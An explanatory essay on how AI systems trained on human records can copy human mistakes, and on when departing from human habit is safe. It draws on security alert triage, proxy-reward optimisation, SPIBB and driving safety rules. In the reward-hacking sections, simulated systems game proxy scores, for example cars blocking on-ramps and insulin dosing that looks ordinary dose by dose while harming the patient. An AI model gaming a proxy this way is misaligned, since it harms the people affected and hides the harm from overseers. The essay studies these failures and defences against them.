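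Very few alerts come from real attacks. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts had a link to a true attack. The figure, one alert in 10,000, comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*

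### How verdicts become training labels

*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that learns from analysts' verdicts. It combines related alerts into *incidents* and suggests whether each is a *true positive* (an attack), a *false positive* (a false alarm) or a *benign positive* (a correct detection of something harmless, such as an outdated program that the organisation has decided to keep).

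The training labels come from analysts at Microsoft's customers, who grade incidents in their daily work. If an incident has several grades, the system uses the most common one and counts a tie as an attack. It retrains every week. Its data include the organisation and the detection rule behind each alert, so it can learn each SOC's tendencies, which may include bad habits.

Microsoft also released a public dataset called GUIDE. It covers two weeks at 6,100 organisations and contains 1 million incidents, 1.6 million alerts and more than 13 million pieces of evidence, such as files and internet addresses. Customers' analysts graded the incidents, and for 26,000 of the alerts the dataset also includes what the analysts did in response.

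Across 12 regions, the system's average precision was 87% and its average recall 86%. Precision is the share of the system's grades that match the analysts', and recall is the share of the analysts' grades that the system reproduces. Freitas and Gharib give a full breakdown for the region that supplied GUIDE:

| Analysts' grade | System: attack | System: benign positive | System: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
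| Attack | 929 | 170 | 50 |
| Benign positive | 62 | 4,748 | 45 |
| False alarm | 66 | 221 | 2,869 |

The system graded 220 attacks as harmless. The paper describes such errors as rare, at 2.4% of all 9,160 incidents in the test, but they were 19% of the 1,149 incidents that analysts had confirmed as attacks. The system may miss fewer attacks in use, because it shows analysts a grade only when the grade is expected to be right at least 90% of the time, which limits it to 41% of incidents.

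Even the 19% covers only attacks that analysts recognised. The customer feedback, which was 89% positive, has the same limitation. It records whether analysts confirmed or dismissed the system's suggestions, and an analyst who makes the same mistake as the system will confirm the wrong suggestion.

Other developers have gone further and let such systems close alerts. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) reports that one system reduced the alerts shown to analysts in a real SOC by 61% over six months, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. According to *CORTEX* (2025), the system does this by imitating analysts' actions. If the false negative rate is measured against analysts' verdicts, an attack that analysts habitually close counts as a correct closure.

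*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) added a second set of labels to GUIDE. Experts ranked the incidents at 499 organisations by how soon an analyst should look at them. They had the full security context of each incident, so their rankings may avoid some of the original analysts' habits. But the experts did not correct the verdicts.

### A perfect score with six missed attacks

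Suppose a security operations center receives 10,000 alerts, 20 from real attacks. Tired analysts escalate 14 of the attacks and wrongly close the other six. For simplicity, assume they also close all 9,980 harmless alerts. A system that copies every verdict scores 100% when graded against those verdicts, but it misses the same six attacks.

| System | Agreement with analysts | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
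| Copies every verdict | 100% | 14 of 20 |
| Makes no mistakes | 99.94% | 20 of 20 |
| Closes every alert | 99.86% | 0 of 20 |

The system that makes no mistakes scores lower than the copy, because the labels count six of the attacks it catches as false alarms. A company choosing by score would therefore pick the copy. A system that never catches anything scores nearly as high as the other two.

A real system would not copy every verdict exactly. It might catch some of the six if the mistakes were one-offs, but not if analysts usually close alerts of that kind.

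### What too many alerts do to analysts

How analysts cope with overload suggests that they share many of their mistakes. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who suppress whole categories of alert, skim the queue by severity or rely too much on the severity scores their tools assign. An attack with a low score can therefore get past most analysts in a SOC, and a system that learns from them will treat low-scoring alerts the same way.

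Researchers have little direct evidence of how often this leads analysts to close real attacks. The survey distinguishes an alert's true label from the label an analyst gives it, but it relies on analysts' own impressions for the claim that their decisions get worse when they face many false alarms.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested part of this claim. The researchers recruited 52 people at a university, mainly through computing courses and email lists, and asked them to judge 50 alerts about logins from two distant places. The false alarm rate was 50% for one group and 86% for the other, which is closer to the rate in real SOCs.

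The typical participant in both groups caught about 85% of the attacks. Precision, the share of escalated alerts that were real attacks, fell from 80% in the first group to 33% in the second. Most of the drop came from the higher proportion of false alarms in the second group's alerts, rather than from worse judgement. Participants in the first group escalated about a fifth of their false alarms. If the second group had judged just as well, its precision would still have been only about 39%, because it had 43 false alarms and seven attacks.

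The effect on speed is more convincing. The second group averaged 21.4 seconds per alert, compared with 15.6 for the first. Neither group worked for more than an hour, so the experiment didn't test performance at the end of a long shift. The researchers also mention a 2018 study by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people did get worse at finding malicious emails, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless. Many real detection systems have a false alarm rate that high.

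Participants never learned whether their decisions were right, and the researchers note that real analysts often don't either. Without that feedback, an analyst can keep a bad habit for years and pass it on to an AI through the training data.

A security operations center (SOC) can reduce its analysts' workload by improving the rules that raise alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules cause much more unnecessary work if they don't limit repeated alerts or distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Applying better design principles at one SOC reduced the workload and maintained coverage. This could improve analysts' verdicts, and any system that learns from them, without changing how the system learns.

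### Checks that do not rely on analysts' verdicts

The SOC needs evidence from another source to discover the six missed attacks. If investigators later find a break-in, they can trace it to the alerts that analysts closed and correct those labels. This works only for attacks that somebody eventually discovers, so the labels for the best-hidden attacks will stay wrong.

The SOC can also have a second analyst re-examine some of the closed alerts. But a random sample of 500 would have only about a 26% chance of including any of the six attacks, and the second analyst may share the first one's habits.

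Planted test attacks are more efficient. Authorised testers imitate an attack without doing harm, and the SOC checks whether anyone escalates the resulting alerts. If analysts or their software close the alerts from 15 of 50 planted attacks, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of attack the testers think of planting.

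Researchers can run a similar check on recorded data where they already know which alerts belong to attacks. *CT0* (2026) describes such a test on 1.59 million alerts in 47,064 groups. An AI model chose about a quarter of the groups for review, and its choices included only 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks. Choosing at random would have found about 26%, and a simple ranking by alert counts found 42.4%. Comparing the model's choices with known attacks revealed how badly a triage system can perform, but the result doesn't show that copying analysts causes such failures, because the model had little more to go on than each alert's type and a rough count.

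Designers can also require stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent classifies an alert, a second challenges the classification and a third decides. The third agent's instructions include a warning that an alert it closes might never be reviewed again. It can close an alert only if the evidence provides a harmless explanation for the activity or the alert itself contains no sign of an attack. Finding no other suspicious events isn't enough. This rule deliberately departs from human habit, since a tired analyst might well close an alert for that reason.

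### Pace as a second limit

The timing of an action can also be human-typical. An analyst might disconnect an infected laptop an hour after the alert, but no analyst does it within two seconds. A system that acts that fast departs from human behavior, even though the action is routine. Designers may impose the human pace deliberately, by making the system wait for an analyst, or accidentally, by training it on records that include analysts' delays, which it then learns to copy.

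Participants in the experiment had all the information on one page and took 21.4 seconds per alert. Even at that pace, one person would need 59 hours to go through 10,000 alerts. If a real investigation takes ten minutes, the same alerts would fill 208 eight-hour shifts. A SOC with that many alerts has to let software close most of them or leave most of them unexamined.

Most figures on how long people take to respond to whole attacks come from companies that sell security services. *CORTEX* cites a 2025 IBM report in which organisations took 241 days to identify and contain a breach. That figure includes the time before anyone noticed the attack, so it is a poor measure of how quickly analysts act on an alert. The security company CrowdStrike reported that in 2024 criminal intruders took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another one. Analysts who reached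 an alert after an hour would often have been too late to prevent that move.

Automation has since made attackers faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). According to the NCSC, the automated tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people working without them. They also learn from failure at once, don't get tired and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that they exploit no new kinds of weakness. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, although later tools may be stealthier.

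These attacks make some old human habits more dangerous. Many organisations leave known weaknesses unrepaired, and for years most avoided harm because few attackers looked for those weaknesses. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned in a speech that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a far larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A system trained on several years of records would learn how much neglect was safe when attackers were slower.

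The NCSC also said that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. This weakens the case for automatic defence at machine speed, because an organisation that fixes its weaknesses in time has fewer attacks to contain. However, an AI system restricted to common practice could leave those weaknesses unfixed.

### When automatic containment does the damage

An attacker usually loses little when an attempt fails, but a defender's mistake affects systems that people are using. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made this argument in September 2026, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). A faulty update can cut off remote access, and a new firewall rule can stop part of a business from working. Defenders also lack a clear sign of success, because a quiet network may mean that the action worked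 or that there was no attack to stop.

Security software has shut down parts of hospitals by mistake. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus program mistook an essential Windows file for a virus and removed it. Computers around the world lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. Some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries.

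Because attacks are rare, even an accurate system will mostly act on false alarms. Suppose an automatic system catches 19 of the 20 attacks in the earlier example and reacts to only 0.5% of the harmless alerts. It disconnects 69 computers, 50 of them by mistake. Freitas and Gharib suggest that full automation needs around 99% confidence. For 99% of its disconnections to be correct, this system could react to no more than about one in 52,000 harmless alerts.

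That standard is too strict for actions that do little harm and are easy to undo. Suppose an attack that spreads does 100 times as much harm as disconnecting an office laptop for the ten minutes an analyst needs to check it. If disconnecting the laptop reliably stops the attack, it is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1%. In the example, 19 of the 69 disconnected computers, or about 28%, were under attack, so the system should disconnect laptops even though most of them will not be under attack. If the computer handles a hospital's drug orders and disconnecting it does 50 times as much harm as disconnecting a laptop, the chance has to exceed 50%, so the system should leave it connected and call an analyst.

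An organisation can make these decisions before an attack. It can authorise software to disconnect office laptops immediately and reconnect them after a set time unless an analyst objects. It can exclude machines that patients or production lines depend on, since even a short disconnection can do lasting harm if it interrupts surgery or spoils a batch of chemicals. It should also limit how many computers the software can disconnect at once, because one faulty rule can affect every machine in the same hour, as the McAfee update did.

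The NCSC similarly recommends judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. It advises organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports. Britain is planning a national system, Cyber Shield, whose AI agents would find weaknesses and defend against them. Computer Weekly reports that the agents might not always need human intervention. Chismon acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to use.

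### What simulated defence shows

Researchers can let a defender trained by machine learning make mistakes in a simulation without harming anyone. The best-known exercises are the CAGE Challenges, run by a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. In the second challenge, in 2022, each entry defended a small simulated office network against scripted attackers. The entry could inspect computers, set up decoys, remove an intruder's software or restore a computer to a clean state.

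Most of these defenders learned by trial and error from a score, and none had to copy analysts, so they could find their own tactics and act at every step. A 2023 analysis of the entries, led by Mitchell Kiely, found that the most effective approach was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system chooses among several specialised defenders. The best tactics depended on which attacker the system faced. These results are encouraging evidence that software can learn useful defence without human examples, but a real attacker can change tactics in ways that a scripted one can't.

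The score also penalized containment only lightly. A defender lost one point for restoring a computer, the same as for leaving an intruder in control of an important server for a single turn. Training on this score encourages a defender to restore a server whenever it suspects an intruder, which could be disastrous in a hospital. The fourth challenge, in 2024, was more realistic about disruption because it included simulated staff and deducted points when they couldn't do their work. But the score covers only the kinds of work its designers thought to include.

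### Insecure code learned from people

Coding assistants can reproduce security flaws that security operations centers (SOCs) later have to defend against. They learn from public code, where programmers often leave such flaws, and *LLMs are Bug Replicators* shows that models can repeat old bugs character for character.

SusVibes, a test published in December 2025, contains 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects. In each case, the programmers' original solution introduced a security flaw. An AI agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%, so about five in six of its working solutions were insecure.

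These figures would be too pessimistic for ordinary programming, because the researchers chose tasks on which people had failed, and newer models may do better. They also don't establish whether the agent learned the flaws from people or made similar mistakes independently. In 2025, Veracode, which sells tools for finding such flaws, tested more than 100 models on tasks where they could introduce one. The models did so 45% of the time, and newer models were no more secure than older ones.

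Insecure code often works until someone attacks it, so a developer who checks only whether a program works will accept the flaw. Separate security tests can find many of these flaws before anyone uses the program. A coding assistant can therefore depart safely from human habit more easily than a system that disconnects computers can, because a developer can test and reject unusual code before it affects anyone.

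## Deciding whether a deviation is safer than the human habit

Few deviations are as easy to test in advance as unusual code, so a designer usually has to decide from an estimate of what would happen. A deviation is worth making when:

estimated fall in harm > allowance for error + harm of surprising others

This is an informal summary, not a theorem from the literature. The *estimated fall in harm* is the expected harm of what people usually do in a situation, minus the expected harm of the deviation if everyone else behaves normally. The estimate has to include rare disasters as well as everyday mistakes. The *allowance for error* is how far the estimate might overstate the benefit because of chance, limited records or a flawed proxy. The *harm of surprising others* is the harm the deviation causes by being unexpected, such as a crash when a car brakes and the driver behind had no reason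 to expect it.

Suppose the usual action does 10 units of harm on average and the deviation does an estimated 6. If the estimate could be wrong by 3 units and surprise adds half a unit, the deviation is worth making. If the estimate could be wrong by 5 units, the designer should keep the usual action and look for better evidence.

Surprise needs its own term because old records can't show how people would react to an action that nobody took. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that simulators have the same gap. A simulator may predict one driving policy's crash rate almost perfectly, but a new policy may occasionally confuse human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't model.

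### Why a wider search needs a larger allowance

Suppose a designer tests 1,000 candidate actions, all exactly as good as the habit, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. The action with the highest result will appear about 3.2 units better than the habit on average, because it is the one with the largest error in its favor. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

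Real candidates usually differ in value, so the last two columns of this table use assumed true benefits with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half a unit.

| Candidates tested | Apparent benefit of the best if none is truly better | Apparent benefit of the best if they differ | Its true benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
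| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 1.1 |

More searching still helps, because the winner's true benefit also grows. But the true benefit is only a fifth of the measured benefit, so the necessary allowance rises from about 1.4 units to more than 4.

The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again on fresh data. The second measurement also has error, but it played no part in choosing the winner, so it is right on average. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on whether someone wants to choose the best option or to know how good that option is. A designer considering a deviation needs to know how good it is, because they could always keep the human habit instead.

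There are two reasons to make an allowance for errors about the deviation but not for errors about the habit. People have usually performed the habit many times, so its harm is better known, and the search for deviations selects those whose errors make them look safer than they are. Neither reason justifies an unlimited allowance, which would keep every human mistake in place.

The allowance also depends on how extreme the errors can be. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses errors whose extremes are more common than in a normal distribution. If the errors followed one distribution in the family it studies, a Weibull with shape ½, and had the same standard deviation of one unit, the best-looking of 1,000 worthless actions would appear about 12 units better than it is.

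Candidates are also hard to count when training does the search, because the optimiser tries an enormous number of small changes to the policy and never produces a list of the ones it rejected.

### A proxy that works only for ordinary behaviour

Retesting the highest-scoring option doesn't help if the score leaves something out, because the second test will leave it out too. Designers usually check a proxy score against what people do, so its errors may be small for common actions and large for rare ones.

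An inequality in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) limits how large they can become. Let *e* be the typical size of the proxy's error across human actions (the square root of its average square), and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the human one. Then:

average error under the new policy ≤ e · √(1 + χ²)

If a system always takes an action that people take with probability *p*, the right-hand side becomes e/√p. The possible error is twice the typical error if a quarter of people take the action, 4.5 times if one in twenty do, and 1,000 times if one in a million do. If nobody takes it, the possible error has no limit.

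Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of a proxy on this difference between common and rare behaviour. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its score has a positive correlation *r* with the true goal across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Outside those situations and actions, the proxy and the true goal can differ by any amount. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system that optimises such a proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy.

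One of their simulations has a few automated cars on a motorway with many simulated human drivers. The true goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, commuting time falls as average speed rises. But when the automated cars were optimised for average speed, they raised it by blocking the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so this failure of the proxy didn't show up in ordinary driving.

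Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on how well an optimised policy does on the true goal:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the score under that policy. The term after the minus sign is an allowance for error, which grows as the proxy gets worse and as the policy moves further from the base policy. χ² measures that distance across both the situations the system reaches and its actions in them.

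A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* makes it possible to check this formula by hand. A language model gives one of three answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the base policy gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with true quality, but C, the worst answer, has the highest proxy score. If the system always gives A, χ² is about 1, and the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.55 standard deviations (the actual gain is 1.0). If it always gives C, χ² is 49, and the formula allows a loss of up to 2.4 standard deviations (the actual loss is 2.2). A designer who relied on the guarantee instead of the proxy score would choose A.

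Laidlaw and colleagues tested restrictions of this kind in several simulations. The table gives the median true score in four of them, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher scores are better, and units differ between rows.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no restriction | Restricted actions | Restricted actions and situations | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
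| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a restriction did far worse than the base policy every time. Restricting only the actions gave no improvement in the pandemic and insulin simulations. The insulin proxy rewarded saving money, so the system gave slightly less insulin than usual at each step. Every dose looked ordinary, but the patient's blood glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. When the restriction also covered situations, the system achieved about 86% of the possible improvement in insulin dosing. It achieved only 11% in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy ignored the political damage caused by decisions.

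These results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because the researchers chose the best penalty strengths using the true score, which a designer would not have. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) makes this criticism and also reports that the trained systems still entered some situations that the base policy never reached. The network that estimates the divergence had received too little training to penalise those situations properly, and training it more made them much rarer.

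Liu and colleagues instead train the system against the worst true goal that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the three-answer example, their guarantee raises the assured gain of always giving A from 0.55 to 0.70 standard deviations. In their simulations, the method did better in the worst case, which is what it optimises, and was competitive on the true goal. Both guarantees exclude any policy that does something the base policy never does, so they can support a rare correction only if the base policy sometimes makes it.

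### When a few errors are enormous

A KL penalty may give no protection if a proxy occasionally makes huge errors. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score while its KL divergence from the base policy stays arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy may perform no better than the base policy at the real task.

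A system can raise its average score by taking actions with extremely high scores, but only very rarely. Suppose the base policy scores about zero on average and the goal is to raise that average by at least 10 points. The system can score more than 1,000 once in 100 decisions, or more than a million once in 100,000. The table compares the divergence when high scores are heavy-tailed (the chance of exceeding *t* is 1/t³) and light-tailed (the chance is e⁻ᵗ).

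| Score to exceed | How often the system does so | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the divergence stays near 10 however the system achieves the gain, but with the heavy tail, more extreme exploitation produces a smaller divergence. The penalty is an average over all the system's decisions, so an action it takes once in 100,000 decisions barely raises the penalty, even though that action produces the entire gain.

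Heavy-tailed errors can also undermine a quantilizer, which picks at random among actions whose score exceeds a threshold. Kwa and colleagues studied such a system and showed that, as the threshold rises, its true performance falls back to the base policy's average if the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does. Nearly every action that passes a very high threshold does so because of the error in its score.

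If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. Current language models may be closer to this case. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores two open-source text-rating models gave to tens of thousands of texts were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, while producing a divergence of about 13. But other researchers have found that hard optimisation of light-tailed scores also makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors and quality are not independent in practice.

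Kwa and colleagues' theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. They think training would more likely move the system far from the base policy. Capping the score prevents this problem but can cause others. If a trading program's rewards are capped, for example, a ruinous loss may be penalized no more than a large one.

In a 2026 training experiment, Zhang and colleagues raised a small rating model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which preserves their order but makes the extremes enormous. They then trained a language model on these scores and judged its answers with a stronger rating model. Under a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising as the language model moved away from its starting point, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties, which penalize large increases in any one answer's probability more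 heavily than KL does, the stronger model's score typically rose and then levelled off.

The same thing happened when the large errors arose naturally. In that test, the language model searched for strings of text fragments that an unaltered rating model wrongly scored highly, including nonsense. Part of the improvement may come from the penalty being stronger rather than better shaped. This is because Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty setting throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order 2 or higher is never smaller than the KL divergence. The final judgments also came from another model, not a person.

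*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. Some restriction is still useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable optimiser causes a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But with the right proxy, a sufficiently constrained optimiser can improve on the present situation even if the proxy contains very little of that information.

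### Changing only what the records support

A designer can also decide action by action whether there is enough evidence to depart from human habit. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, describe an algorithm for this, SPIBB, that learns from a fixed set of records.

SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold *N*, the system must take that action exactly as often as the base policy does. The remaining probability all goes to the action with the best estimated long-term score among those that meet the threshold. The system then recalculates the scores, because its new choices will lead to different situations, and repeats the process until the policy stops changing.

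Suppose the records cover 1,000 arrivals at an empty stop sign. Drivers rolled through 705 times, stopped fully 240 times and drove straight through 55 times. With a threshold of 100, SPIBB has enough records to compare rolling with stopping. If stopping scores better, the car stops fully 94.5% of the time, up from 24% for the drivers. It still drives straight through the other 5.5% of the time, because SPIBB has too few records to judge that action and has to copy the drivers' rate.

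A variant lets the system take a rarely recorded action less often than people do, but never more often. In this example, the system could stop every time. The variant has no proven guarantee, but it did better than the original in most of the researchers' tests.

For the original algorithm, the guarantee is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the base policy by no more than:

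(4V / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2·S·A·2^S / δ)) − estimated gain

*V* is the largest possible total score, *S* is the number of situations, and *A* is the number of actions. γ, a number just below 1, sets how far ahead the system looks. The formula subtracts an estimated benefit from an allowance for error, and the allowance halves each time *N* quadruples.

In practice the allowance is very large. The researchers' simplest test was a grid of 25 squares with four moves, where the base policy scored 0.4 and the best policy scored 0.6. With δ = 0.05 and an estimated gain of 0.2, the formula would require about 8 million records of every move on every square to rule out a loss. The researchers instead used thresholds of around 5 to 20 records.

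The algorithm nevertheless worked well with these low thresholds. Over 100,000 repetitions, ordinary learning from records improved on the base policy on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, usually because a move that appeared only once or twice in the records happened to turn out well. Even in the worst 1% of runs, SPIBB roughly matched or beat the base policy, except that it did slightly worse in some cases with very little data and a low threshold. In a harder test with a simulated helicopter, ordinary learning did worse than the base policy on average, while SPIBB did better. These experiments are better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

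SPIBB's caution was a disadvantage in tests where the base policy was bad. On small datasets, ordinary learning performed better and was also safer. If people usually make a serious mistake, copying them wherever there is little data preserves much of the harm.

SPIBB also can't find a good action that nobody has tried. The action's count is zero, so SPIBB copies the base policy's probability for it, which is also zero. The overlap problem in medical records has the same cause, and a larger dataset doesn't help unless it includes someone who acted differently. SPIBB also relies on the recorded score, so it protects against too little evidence but not against a proxy that leaves something out.

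Later versions relax other limits. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a limit that permits larger changes where the estimates are more certain. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) shows that the method still works when the system has to infer the base policy from the records, as it must when the records come from people. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes a system that keeps acting while it learns and limits each update to policies near its current one. Such a system can move far from human habit in small steps, but only where it is safe to collect new data along the way.

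### Forbidding dangerous situations instead of unusual actions

If designers can say exactly which situations are dangerous, they can forbid those and leave the system free to do anything else. For driving, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). The rules express five common-sense principles mathematically. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, insist on right of way or ignore places where the view is blocked, and should avoid any accident they can without causing another.

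For a car following another in the same direction, RSS defines the smallest safe gap as:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b) − v_f²/(2·B)

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to *a* before it responds and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at no more than *B*. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. Jin's car-following formula is very similar, but RSS also covers a rear car that is still accelerating when the front car brakes.

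Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h, the response time is half a second, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.2 metres before it brakes and 27.7 metres while braking, and the front car needs 12.1 metres to stop. The safe gap is therefore about 23 metres.

When the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and then must brake at a rate of at least *b* until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car works by induction. Each dangerous period begins when the gap is just large enough for this response to work, so it ends without a collision, and the next one begins the same way. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result with a computer-checked proof for cars moving along a lane.

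At a safe distance, the car can do things that no human driver does, such as stopping fully at every sign or starting to brake half a second earlier than anyone would. RSS doesn't depend on how often people have taken an action, so, unlike SPIBB, it allows a good action that nobody has tried.

The rules depend instead on assumptions about other drivers. As in Jin's model, the rear car may crash if the front car brakes harder than the formula assumes. But assuming the worst is impractical. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car in the example would need a gap of 35 metres, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the assumed values. They also warn that overly defensive driving would confuse human drivers, which would increase the harm from surprise.

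RSS can't ensure that a car is never in an accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't prevent the cars around it from hitting it. The aim of RSS is that the car never causes an accident. The car also has to perceive the road correctly.

This approach suits driving because collisions are easy to define and a car can usually avoid them. But a patient with septic shock is already in a dangerous state when treatment starts, so a rule that forbids dangerous states gives the doctor little guidance. Designers who can list some dangers but also need to learn from records can combine the two approaches. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by adding a safety shield to safe policy improvement.

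### Four cases

A full stop at a stop sign easily passes the comparison. It prevents very little harm at any one junction, but the other terms are also small. Traffic law specified this action before anyone searched the data, so there is no selection effect. Enough drivers already stop fully that records are plentiful and the action is familiar.

Earlier braking passes if the designer requires a clear margin over the human habit. Ren and colleagues compared the recorded path with about 130 alternatives for each scene. If all of these were equally good and had independent errors, the best would still appear about 2.6 units better. Similar paths probably have similar errors, so the real effect is likely to be smaller, but it fits their finding that switching to any higher-scoring path made the car perform worse. Surprise is a small concern, since braking earlier for a real hazard also warns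 the driver behind.

The evidence does not yet show that starting vasopressin earlier is safer than doctors' usual practice. The learned rule is estimated to lower a 40% death rate to 35%, but at the cautious end of the confidence interval the rate would fall only to about 38%. Allowing for chance therefore removes more than half of the benefit, and unrecorded differences between patients could account for the rest. A randomised trial would reduce this uncertainty. Hospital staff know the drug well, so the risk of surprising them with an earlier start is a minor concern.

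Whether containment should be automatic depends on the machine. In the earlier example, disconnecting a suspect laptop prevents an estimated 28 units of harm and does one unit of harm to the person who suddenly loses the use of it. Even if the estimate were 20 times too high, the software should still disconnect the laptop. Suddenly losing the computer that handles a hospital's drug orders does 50 units of harm, so disconnecting it automatically would do more harm than it is expected to prevent, even before allowing for error in the estimate.

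## Keeping people able to judge unusual actions

The estimate that favours a deviation can be wrong, so people need a way to catch the mistake. An *overseeable deviation* is one that a responsible person can notice, judge in time, and stop or undo.

Starting vasopressin early can meet all of these conditions. A doctor has to order the drug, so they will see the suggestion. They also have time to think about it and can stop the infusion later. But when a car brakes half a second earlier than a person would, nobody has time to judge the decision first. People can only approve a rule for such cases beforehand, as when an organisation authorises software to disconnect laptops. People can also fail to notice that something is unusual. In the insulin simulation of Laidlaw and colleagues, every dose looked ordinary, so someone who checked one dose at a time would have found nothing to question.

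### Asking when unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that acts alone only to the extent that its plausible models of a person agree, and otherwise asks the person to choose.

The imitator starts with a set of models that predict the person's actions and gives each one a weight. Whenever the person acts, the models that predicted the action well gain weight. The imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the person with the remaining probability.

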